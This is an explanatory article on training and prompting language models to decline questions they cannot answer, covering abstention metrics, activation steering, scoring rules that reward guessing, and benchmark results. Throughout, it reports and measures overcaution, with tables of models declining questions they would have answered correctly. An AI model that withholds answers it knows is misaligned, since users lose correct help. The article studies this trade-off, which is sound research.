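# Steering and abstention training: making language models decline questions they cannot answer

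## Questions a model cannot answer, and how abstention is measured

A large language model is trained on a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a question, it usually produces an answer, even if its training did not supply one. Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. A model abstains when it gives no substantive answer because it lacks the information to answer correctly. Instructions, further training and edits to a model's internal activations can all make it abstain more often, but it then also tends to decline questions it would have answered correctly.

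A model asked "Who is the mother of Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours?" can name Maria Amalia of Naples and Sicily (correct), name another woman (wrong), or reply that it has no information (declined). Louis was her son with the French king Louis-Philippe. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, could not answer. After being trained to abstain, the model declined in all ten replies shown in the paper. One of those replies also mentioned a nonexistent Duke of Nemours, said to have lived from 1868 to 1926.

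Real replies do not always fit neatly into the three outcomes. Jung and Gonen (2026) read 64 replies that counted as abstentions in *PhantomBench*, a test built on things that do not exist. About 36% of the 64 replies made specific claims about something related, and 17% of the 64 contained a falsehood.

### Four conditions that studies often mix

The duke's mother is on record, so a model that cannot name her lacks a fact that a larger model may well have. Researchers therefore have to write a new list of such questions for every model. This is laborious, and many use questions about invented entities instead.

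Jung and Gonen made more than 60,000 invented names, such as "Battle for Wagner", by recombining pieces of real ones and keeping only those with no match in a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. Any details in a model's answer about the Battle for Wagner are false because the name is invented, so researchers can grade the answer without an answer key. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) also uses invented names, in this case to represent missing knowledge. It pairs "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with the same question about an invented novel.

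Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined questions about invented, rare and common things, across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. Abstention rates for invented things correlated at 0.755 with those for rare real things, but at only 0.322 with those for common things. This supports using invented names as a rough proxy for rare ones when ranking models, but it does not show that the same internal process is at work in both cases. The best reply also differs. A model should answer a question about a rare thing if it knows the answer, but if asked about an invented battle, it should say that there seems to have been no such battle.

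Other questions cannot be answered by anyone. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions, sorted into six scenarios: no agreed answer exists, the premise is false, the information is out of date, the answer is a matter of taste, the context lacks a needed detail, or the asker's intention is unclear. One example gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. Extra knowledge would not help the model here. It has to notice that the weight is missing, which is a different skill from noticing that a name is unfamiliar. The models tested, mostly from 2024, declined nearly every question in one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, and almost none in a set of medical cases with details removed.

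Finally, a model may have to answer from a passage that does not contain the answer. It can still be expected to decline even if it learned the fact in training, because the user asked about the document. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes failures to follow the passage from gaps in training. In one of its examples, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a model asked where the games were held according to the document replies "Paris", which is factually correct but contradicts the document.

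A method that works for one condition may not work for another. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) steered a small model toward abstention and found the clearest gains on unanswerable mathematics, with weaker results on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The intervention was derived from mathematics problems, which may partly explain the weaker results.

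### Labelling questions as known or unknown

To find out which real facts a model knows, researchers ask it the same question repeatedly. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, with some randomness, and checked each against a reference. They classed a question as known if at least seven answers were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong, and they left out questions with four to six right answers.

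With Llama-3.1-8B, this middle group made up only about 7% of TriviaQA (general trivia), 5% of PopQA (facts about entities of varying fame) and 3% of a larger set of questions about songs, films, cities and sports players. It causes disproportionate trouble because its labels can depend on chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, ten samples will label it known in 17% of cases and unknown in another 17%. With only one sample per question, the middle group can't be filtered out, and every such question is labeled known or unknown at random.

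An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, argue that this noise spoils training. Many methods teach a model to say "I don't know" wherever its one recorded answer was wrong, so lucky guesses and badly formatted right answers lead to contradictory labels for very similar questions. As a comparison, they tested a stricter remedy that keeps only questions the model answers correctly in all ten attempts or in none. This gives clean labels, but users still ask the questions in between, and a test set without them makes any method look better at separating what the model can answer from what it cannot than it will be in use.

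Cut-offs also differ so much between studies that the labels are hardly comparable. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a reinforcement learning method, labels a question unknown only if none of 256 sampled answers is correct. A question that a model answers correctly three times in ten is unknown under the rule of Yang and colleagues, but almost certainly would not be under TruthRL's.

Sampling is also limited because it measures only what a model produces, which can be less than what it stores. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained a classifier on the internal activations of three small models to score candidate answers. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. This limit matters less for abstention, because a model that never produces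 the right answer should decline whatever its activations contain.

### Coverage, hallucination rate and over-abstention

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a model knows the answers to 600 and does not know the other 400. For simplicity, assume that every answer to a known question is right and every answer to an unknown one is wrong. Two methods produce different versions of the model, Model A and Model B. Model A declines 30 known and 160 unknown questions, while Model B declines 120 known and 320 unknown.

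*Coverage* is the share of all questions that the model answers. Model A answers 810 of 1,000, or 81%, and model B answers 56%. The *hallucination rate* is the share of unknown questions that the model answers anyway. Model A answers 240 of 400, or 60%, and model B answers 20%. *Over-abstention* means declining questions the model could have answered correctly. Model A declines 30 of 600 such questions, or 5%, and model B declines 20%.

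| | Never declines | Model A | Model B | Declines 44% at random | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 81% | 56% | 56% | 0% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 60% | 20% | 56% | 0% |
| Over-abstention | 0% | 5% | 20% | 44% | 100% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 40% | 30% | 14% | 40% | undefined |
| Correct answers given up per wrong answer removed | – | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

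The two right-hand columns show why a fall in the hallucination rate proves nothing by itself. A model that always declines gets a perfect score, and one that declines at random cuts the rate from 100% to 56% without judging which questions it can answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about random withholding in general.

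In Jung and Gonen's tests, the three models that most often declined questions about invented things (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to decline more questions about common real things. Some of their apparent caution was therefore a general reluctance to answer.

The last row of the table gives the ratio that matters most to a user, the number of correct answers lost per wrong answer removed, but this ratio depends on the mix of questions. On PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B had 3,565 known questions and 9,931 unknown ones. Declining at random there would lose only 0.36 correct answers per wrong answer removed, which looks slightly better than Model B's result even though it takes no skill. Ratios from different datasets should therefore not be compared without the random-declining baseline for each.

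Published hallucination rates need the same care, because the term "hallucination rate" refers to at least three different quantities. Yang and colleagues calculate it over unknown questions, as above, which gives Model A a rate of 60%. Wei and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, which would give 24%. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by attempted answers, which would give 30%.

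### Comparing methods along a curve

Any single score for abstention must set how heavily to penalise a wrong answer relative to a declined question, and that choice determines which of the two models ranks higher. Overall accuracy treats a declined question as an error, and A scores higher on it, 57% to 48%. Wei and colleagues subtract the percentage of wrong answers from accuracy, and B scores higher on that measure, 40 points to 33.

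Zhang and colleagues propose keeping coverage separate from *risk*, the share of given answers that are wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers with a "reject option", which weighed the harm of an error against the harm of rejecting a case. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the formula for risk as E/(C + E), where C is the number of correct answers and E is the number of wrong ones. Risk is undefined for a model that always declines.

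If a system has an adjustable confidence threshold, moving the threshold traces a curve of risk against coverage, and a lower curve is better. A model trained to abstain usually gives only a single point, so a fair test adjusts the other system to the same coverage and compares the risks there. To reach B's coverage, A would have to decline 250 more questions. If A would have got 160 of those wrong, its risk would exactly match B's 14%. A is better at choosing which questions to decline if the number is higher than 160, and B is better if it is lower. The original figures don't include that number, so they can't show which system is better.

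Many published results don't show how two models would compare if they answered the same share of questions. On short questions written from Wikipedia pages, Bang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% and got 27% of its answers wrong, while GPT-4o declined 4% and got 45% of its answers wrong. Both models are from 2024, so these numbers are dated. GPT-4o gave far more correct answers, but the figures don't show how it would have done if it had answered only the 43% of questions it was most confident about, the same share that Llama answered.

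Matching coverage leaves one confusion, because training can change the answers as well as the decision to give them. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects exactly. At coverage *c*,

risk = *r*₀/*c* − *G*(answering) − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*(distinguishing)

Here *r*₀ is the risk before any abstention. *G*(answering) is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*(distinguishing) is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. For Model A, *r*₀ is 40%, training changed none of the answers it gave, and 160 of its 190 declined questions (84%) were unknown. The formula gives 49.4 − 0 − 19.8, or 29.6%, as in the table. A method that improves only *G*(answering) makes the model's answers more accurate without improving its choice of which questions to decline.

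### Reading and editing a model's activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token has one vector, a long list of numbers, that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is called the *residual stream*, and its values on a given input are called activations. Qwen3-4B, the model that Itai and colleagues mainly study, has 36 layers and a vector of 2,560 numbers for each token.

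A *direction* is a fixed vector in that space along which some property varies, such as whether the model knows the person in the question. The usual recipe is a *difference in means*. Yang and colleagues record the activation at the last token of each question, average it over unknown questions, average it over known ones, and subtract the second average from the first. (Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active components, supply directions in another way.)

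A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. An and colleagues fit one that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the model will answer correctly. They use a total of zero as the boundary between known and unknown, and the distance from zero as a measure of confidence.

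*Steering* writes to the residual stream while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

With the direction above, a positive strength pushes the model toward abstention and a negative one toward answering. A strength of 1 moves the average activation for known questions exactly to the original average for unknown questions. Yang and colleagues chose a much larger strength, 4, to construct their training targets. The basic formula shifts known and unknown questions by the same amount, so any selectivity must come from their different starting positions. Successful steering doesn't show that the model relies on this direction when it declines without steering. An accurate probe doesn't show this either, since information can be readable in the activations without affecting the output.

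The families of methods differ in where they act. Instructions change the prompt and leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights, the numbers fixed by training, so the new behaviour is present in every later conversation. Steering changes the activations during a run, and its effect ends when the operator removes it, although Yang and colleagues also train that effect into the weights. A separate filter can sit outside the model and withhold answers after the model produces them, which is how Zhang and colleagues obtain a full curve from one model. The earlier survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) sorts methods by stage instead (pretraining, alignment, inference), so instructions and steering fall under one heading.

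## Scoring rules that reward guessing

Without instructions or training to abstain, language models tend to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

The paper traces such guesses to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't infer one it hasn't seen. It has still learned that a date comes after "was born on", so it supplies one anyway. For arbitrary facts like these, the paper proves that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get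 at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Many birthdays that appear only once therefore imply many others that the text never mentions.

This bound applies to a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, which is what pretraining aims for. It need not hold for the finished model. For example, a system that looks up stored answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Later training could make a language model behave more like this system, and the second half of the paper tries to explain why it has not gone further.

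### Right-or-wrong grading

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point.

Kalai and colleagues prove that under binary grading, "I don't know" is never the best reply, whatever the test-taker believes and however uncertain those beliefs are. They call a grader binary if it scores every response either 0 or 1, gives at least one response a 1, and gives every abstention a 0. The test-taker knows that some response earns the point, but not which one. Since the number of plausible responses is finite, at least one of them must have a positive chance of earning the point, so it has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues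 call the proof trivial. The result does not cover tests such as AbstentionBench, which give credit for declining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks featured on prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common binary grading is. They include GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a reply with some factual errors or hallucinations and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user, so "I don't know" can score below a partly false answer. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the paper notes that some less prominent tests accept "I don't know".

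*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

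The authors then told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini stopped declining almost entirely and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini, and 76.7% wrong. When it declined as usual, its accuracy had been 5.8 percentage points lower and its error rate 55.9 points lower, so it gave up about 0.10 correct answers for each wrong answer it avoided. If it had declined questions at random, it would have given up about 0.28.

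The *Nature* version also tests a simple filter on four larger models from 2025. Each model answers every question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they don't, the filter replaces the answer with "I don't know". The shares below are calculated from the published scores, so the ratios are approximate.

| | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Correct answers given up per wrong answer removed | The same, declining at random |
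|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The filter selects far better than chance in all four cases, but it lowers every model's accuracy. A developer who compared the models with and without the filter by accuracy alone would reject the filter each time.

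### How a penalty sets a confidence threshold

The classic remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L*. Answering then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence *t*, an examiner sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The condition becomes *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

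Reinforcement learning often uses a different scale, with +1 for a correct answer, *r* for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so answering is better than abstaining only if 2*p* − 1 > *r*, that is, if *p* > (1 + *r*)/2. With *r* = 0 the threshold is 50%, and with *r* = 0.5 it is 75%. Setting *r* to −1 treats an abstention like an error and lowers the threshold to zero, as under ordinary accuracy. The two scales are interchangeable for finding the best choice, because adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes which option has the highest expected reward.

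The table below shows scores for Model A (570 correct answers, 240 wrong) and Model B (480 correct, 80 wrong) from the earlier 1,000-question example at five penalties.

| Penalty | Threshold | Never declines | Model A | Model B | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 600 | 570 | 480 | 0 |
| 0.5625 | 36% | 375 | 435 | 435 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 330 | 400 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −600 | −150 | 240 | 0 |
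| 9 | 90% | −3,000 | −1,590 | −240 | 0 |

A and B tie at a penalty of 0.5625 because B gives 90 fewer correct answers and 160 fewer wrong ones, and 90/160 is 0.5625. The penalty is the number of correct answers an examiner is willing to lose to avoid one wrong answer, so anyone willing to lose more than 0.5625 should prefer B. At a penalty of 9, both models score worse than a program that always replies "I don't know".

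Several national exams penalize wrong answers or once did, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the rule before they start, but language models usually do not. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" earns 0. They also want this wording added to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because they think a new hallucination test would be outweighed by the many existing tests that reward guessing. SimpleQA supports this concern, since companies often quote plain accuracy on it even though its creators did not intend that.

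Stating the penalty also lets a single model perform best under every scoring rule, because it can adapt to each examiner. When the penalty is unstated, a cautious model may suit one examiner and a bold model another, but no imperfect model is best for all of them. The authors call this ability to adapt behavioural calibration. An examiner can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

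### Benchmarks that subtract for wrong answers

The most visible test with a penalty is AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 economically relevant topics. The score, which ranges from −100 to 100, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and a threshold of 50%, above which answering raises a model's expected score.

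Scores have risen quickly. At launch only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page later listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43 on the 6,000-question version. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

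Much of this rise came from models knowing more. Artificial Analysis (2025) had attributed Anthropic's early lead to a low hallucination rate. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) credited its accuracy instead. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the model ranked only 15th at avoiding wrong answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 then scored 7 points higher than its predecessor, while its hallucination rate rose 14 percentage points to 50%.

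The company defines hallucination rate differently, as the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined or answered only in part. This resembles the rate over unknown questions, but it can rise without any increase in errors. If a model learns to correctly answer questions it used to decline, the number of wrong answers stays the same while the denominator shrinks.

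However, Claude Fable 5.1 made more errors than Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, correct and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points. These changes cancel out under a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so the score stayed level. The newer model would have scored lower with a penalty of 3.

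The two leading companies' models now look much like Models A and B. On the revised test, Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of questions correctly and, judging by its score, about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, and its published figures imply that it answers about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Carbon scores higher under the official penalty, Fable 5.1 scores higher without one, and they would tie at a penalty of about 0.5. A model can therefore abstain as often as Carbon does and still have broad knowledge, but it is unclear from these figures whether Carbon is better at choosing which questions to decline or just declines more. The comparison also involves a third model, because Anthropic's service passes some requests flagged for safety to an older one. For Fable 5, this happened on 9% of the benchmark's questions.

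A low hallucination rate alone proves little here too. On the original questions the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Penalties have also begun to enter general rankings, as Kalai and colleagues asked. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in the company's main index of model ability, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Under this weighting, a model can lose points by learning correct answers. A model that gets 2,040 of 3,000 questions right and 660 wrong and declines 300, which is close to Fable 5.1's record, earns 8.36 of the 15 points. If it learned the answers to 100 of the questions it had declined, it would earn 8.30. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and declined questions combined, so it rises when the model declines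 fewer questions, even if it makes no more errors. Here that rise outweighs the gain in accuracy. The benchmark's own score, correct answers minus wrong ones, does not have this flaw.

### Whether different grading would be enough

The claim that grading causes guessing has two steps. The first, that binary grading makes guessing the best strategy, is certain. The second is an empirical claim that models come to guess because their developers pursue high scores. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the preprint he co-wrote. The experiments added for *Nature* vary the prompt, the scoring and the filter, but they do not test the second step directly, which would require training one model under two scoring rules and comparing the results.

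OpenAI released GPT-5-mini when the leading benchmarks rewarded guessing, even though the model declined most SimpleQA questions and scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor. Leaderboards evidently put pressure on developers without determining what they do. Developers can also choose their own training rewards regardless of how leaderboards score answers, and later work on reinforcement learning uses separate rewards for abstaining.

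A stated penalty helps only if the model can judge its own chances. Kalai and colleagues told the four models in their filter experiment the penalty for an error. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they remained far too confident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative scores without the filter, so they would have done better to decline every question.

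The filter improved every model's score at every stated penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the authors used a different filter there. They had instructed the model never to abstain, so this filter picked the better of two answers instead of withholding one.

Overconfidence and underconfidence both lower a model's score, though not equally. Suppose the threshold is 75%. A model that is 80% confident on questions it gets right half the time will answer them and lose an average of one point per question. A model that is 60% confident on questions it would get right 80% of the time will decline them and miss an average of 0.2 points per question. A developer who knows that a model is right only half the time when it is 80% confident can correct for this by moving the threshold, but no threshold helps if the model is equally confident in its right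 and wrong answers.

Evidence from 2023 suggests that later training makes this worse. In OpenAI's data on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Good calibration would not be enough either, because a model that always answers wrongly and assigns 0% confidence to each answer is perfectly calibrated but still gives its user only false answers.

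Nobody has a principled way to choose *t* for all uses. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and that OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. For testing, they argue, the choice hardly matters as long as the question states it, and even random thresholds would do. This works for exams, but in ordinary use people rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so in practice the developer has to choose the default. A model could follow every stated threshold and still guess whenever the user mentions none. Only tests that leave the rule unstated measure this default behaviour, which is a good reason to keep some of them and change how they score errors.

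Three outcomes are also a crude scale. A wrong birthday counts the same as a wrong drug dose, and there is no category for a hedged answer such as "probably 1868, but check". The framework would class an answer several paragraphs long as an error even if only one detail among many were false. Giving the model a search engine removes some ignorance, but under binary grading the model still scores best by guessing whenever the search fails.

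A more sweeping objection is that no change of incentives can succeed because hallucination is mathematically unavoidable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) offer a proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They assign each possible model an input and define the true answer to that input as something other than the model's output, so every model is wrong somewhere. But the proof counts any mismatch as a hallucination, even a reply of "I don't know". Their theorem about the halting problem (whether a given computer program will ever stop) likewise allows only the outputs yes and no. These results establish that no model can answer everything correctly. A system can still avoid false answers by answering fewer questions, as the stored table that declines all other questions shows. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same reply to claims of inevitability. Mohsin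 and colleagues agree with Kalai and colleagues about grading, and list benchmarks that reward confident fabrication among the causes of hallucination.

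## Instructions to answer only when certain

The easiest way to make a model decline questions it cannot answer is to instruct it to answer only when certain. An instruction needs no training and no access to the model's weights or activations, so it is the baseline for methods that take more work. Fine-tuning or steering is worth the extra effort only if it removes as many wrong answers as a good prompt does while losing fewer correct ones.

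| Form | Typical wording | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | "If you don't know, say 'I don't know'." | Notice that it is unsure, and decide how unsure is too unsure |
| Order | "Answer only if you are certain. Wrong answers do harm." | The same, with a stricter standard |
| Stated threshold | "Answer only if you are more than 75% confident." | Estimate its chance of being right and compare it with the number |
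| Examples | A few sample questions, some answered "I don't know" | Work out from other questions where to draw the line on this one |
| Self-rating | "Here is your answer. How likely is it to be correct?" | Judge a finished answer, which a program then shows or withholds |

### Permission, warnings and examples

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested giving models permission to say "I don't know" to PopQA questions, using GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the older Llama-3-8B. Whenever a model said "I don't know", they had it give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. The table below counts a question as known if the model's one answer or guess was right, which is a looser test than sampling ten answers.

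They compared permission to abstain with I-CALM, a longer prompt they wrote. I-CALM includes a request for a confidence rating, a set of payoffs (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, +0.4 for "I don't know") and principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. They also ranked answers by the model's stated confidence and kept the same number of top-ranked answers as the model gave under I-CALM. The last two columns are calculated from their published figures.

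| Model | Method | Coverage | Hallucination rate | Over-abstention | Correct answers given up per wrong answer removed | The same, declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Permission | 29% | 12% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 19% | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| | Ranking by confidence | 56% | 34% | 18% | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission | 70% | 53% | 16% | 0.46 | 1.32 |
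| | I-CALM | 71% | 50% | 12% | 0.29 | 1.20 |
| | Ranking by confidence | 71% | 52% | 15% | 0.39 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | Permission | 0.2% | 0% | 99% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| | I-CALM | 45% | 32% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| | Ranking by confidence | 45% | 36% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Given the same permission to decline, one model still answered 70% of questions and another answered almost none. Llama did no better than if it had declined at random. On GPT-5 mini, the permission prompt prevented most wrong answers but also withheld more than half of the right ones. The longer prompt did better than the permission prompt on Gemini at nearly the same coverage, so the gain there came from choosing better which questions to decline. On GPT-5 mini, the two prompts produced very different coverage, so their ratios are harder to compare.

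When Zong and colleagues removed the request for a confidence rating from the longer prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and it got worse at choosing which questions to answer.

Researchers have tested stronger wording for longer. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), presented at the COLING conference in 2025, uses 2,900 multiple-choice questions, 900 of them new and the rest adapted from the datasets MMLU and PopQA. Each question has a fifth option, "I Don't Know/None of the above", which is right in half of the questions because the correct option was replaced with a wrong one. The study then added a warning about the consequences of wrong answers, or a harsher version that put the model under emotional pressure. The models are old, but the study scores answerable and unanswerable questions separately, which many later ones do not.

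On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the plain warning raised GPT-4 Turbo's correct abstentions on unanswerable questions from 26% to 39%, while its correct answers to answerable questions fell from 77% to 75%. For the much smaller Mistral 7B, correct abstentions rose from 19% to 71%, and correct answers fell from 47% to 27%. With the harsher warning, correct abstentions were higher than with the plain one for GPT-4 Turbo, at 44%, but lower for Mistral, at 30%. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that the harsher text was too complicated for the smaller models to follow.

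Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason step by step helped more than the harsher warning. Combined with the plain warning, it brought correct abstentions to 59% and correct answers to 79%, both higher than with the question alone. On questions about the theory of Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition, the same combination raised correct abstentions from 33% to 85% but lowered correct answers from 48% to 33%.

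Adding five worked examples to the warning made little difference to GPT-4 Turbo. The examples partly undid the warning's effect on Mistral, whose correct abstentions dropped from 71% to 47% while its correct answers recovered from 27% to 40%. Examples from other questions can show a model the format of an abstention, but not which facts it lacks.

These unanswerable questions also test something other than ignorance, because a model can use knowledge of the right answer to recognize that it is missing from the list and choose the fifth option. That may be why GPT-4 Turbo did well on PopQA, where it reached 98% correct abstentions and 87% correct answers with the plain warning.

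An instruction can be enough when the model only has to check whether it has been given evidence. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that an instruction alone removed every hallucination by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in its main test, but both models also declined about 10% of the answerable items. In a further test of 100 questions without supporting text, both models declined every question, though a model that always declines would have had the same result.

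Warnings can also mislead models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although all of them did. Correct answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% and wrong ones from 36.3% to 13.4%. GPT-4o lost about 1.5 correct answers for each wrong one it avoided, only slightly better than the 1.75 expected from declining at random.

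The model's probabilities were a far better guide to which answers were right. On separate questions from the same set, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4o to be careful made it use only a little of this information.

### Whether the number in the prompt matters

A stated threshold is meant to stop the model from deciding for itself how certain it must be to answer. Kalai and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on SimpleQA and found that stating the scoring rule helped. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it raised the models' scores per 100 questions as follows. The last column shows the scores with the filter that withholds inconsistent answers, without the rule being stated.

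| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Filter, rule not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 |

For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, one added instruction did as well as a filter that calls the model three times per question. The filter was clearly better for the other two models.

Other tests found that changing the penalty for wrong answers had almost no effect. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini that they would lose from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models still answered nearly every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer changed little. *Honesty over Accuracy*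 (2025) reports the same for 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical questions and GPQA, with penalties from 1 to 100.

The type of question probably explains part of the disagreement. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions without being told of any penalty, yet it rarely declined questions from Humanity's Last Exam. An obscure date may be easier to recognise as unknown than the answer to a hard problem that the model can start to work on.

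Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of stating a confidence threshold from that of the surrounding wording. The main tests used 12 versions of four small open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%.

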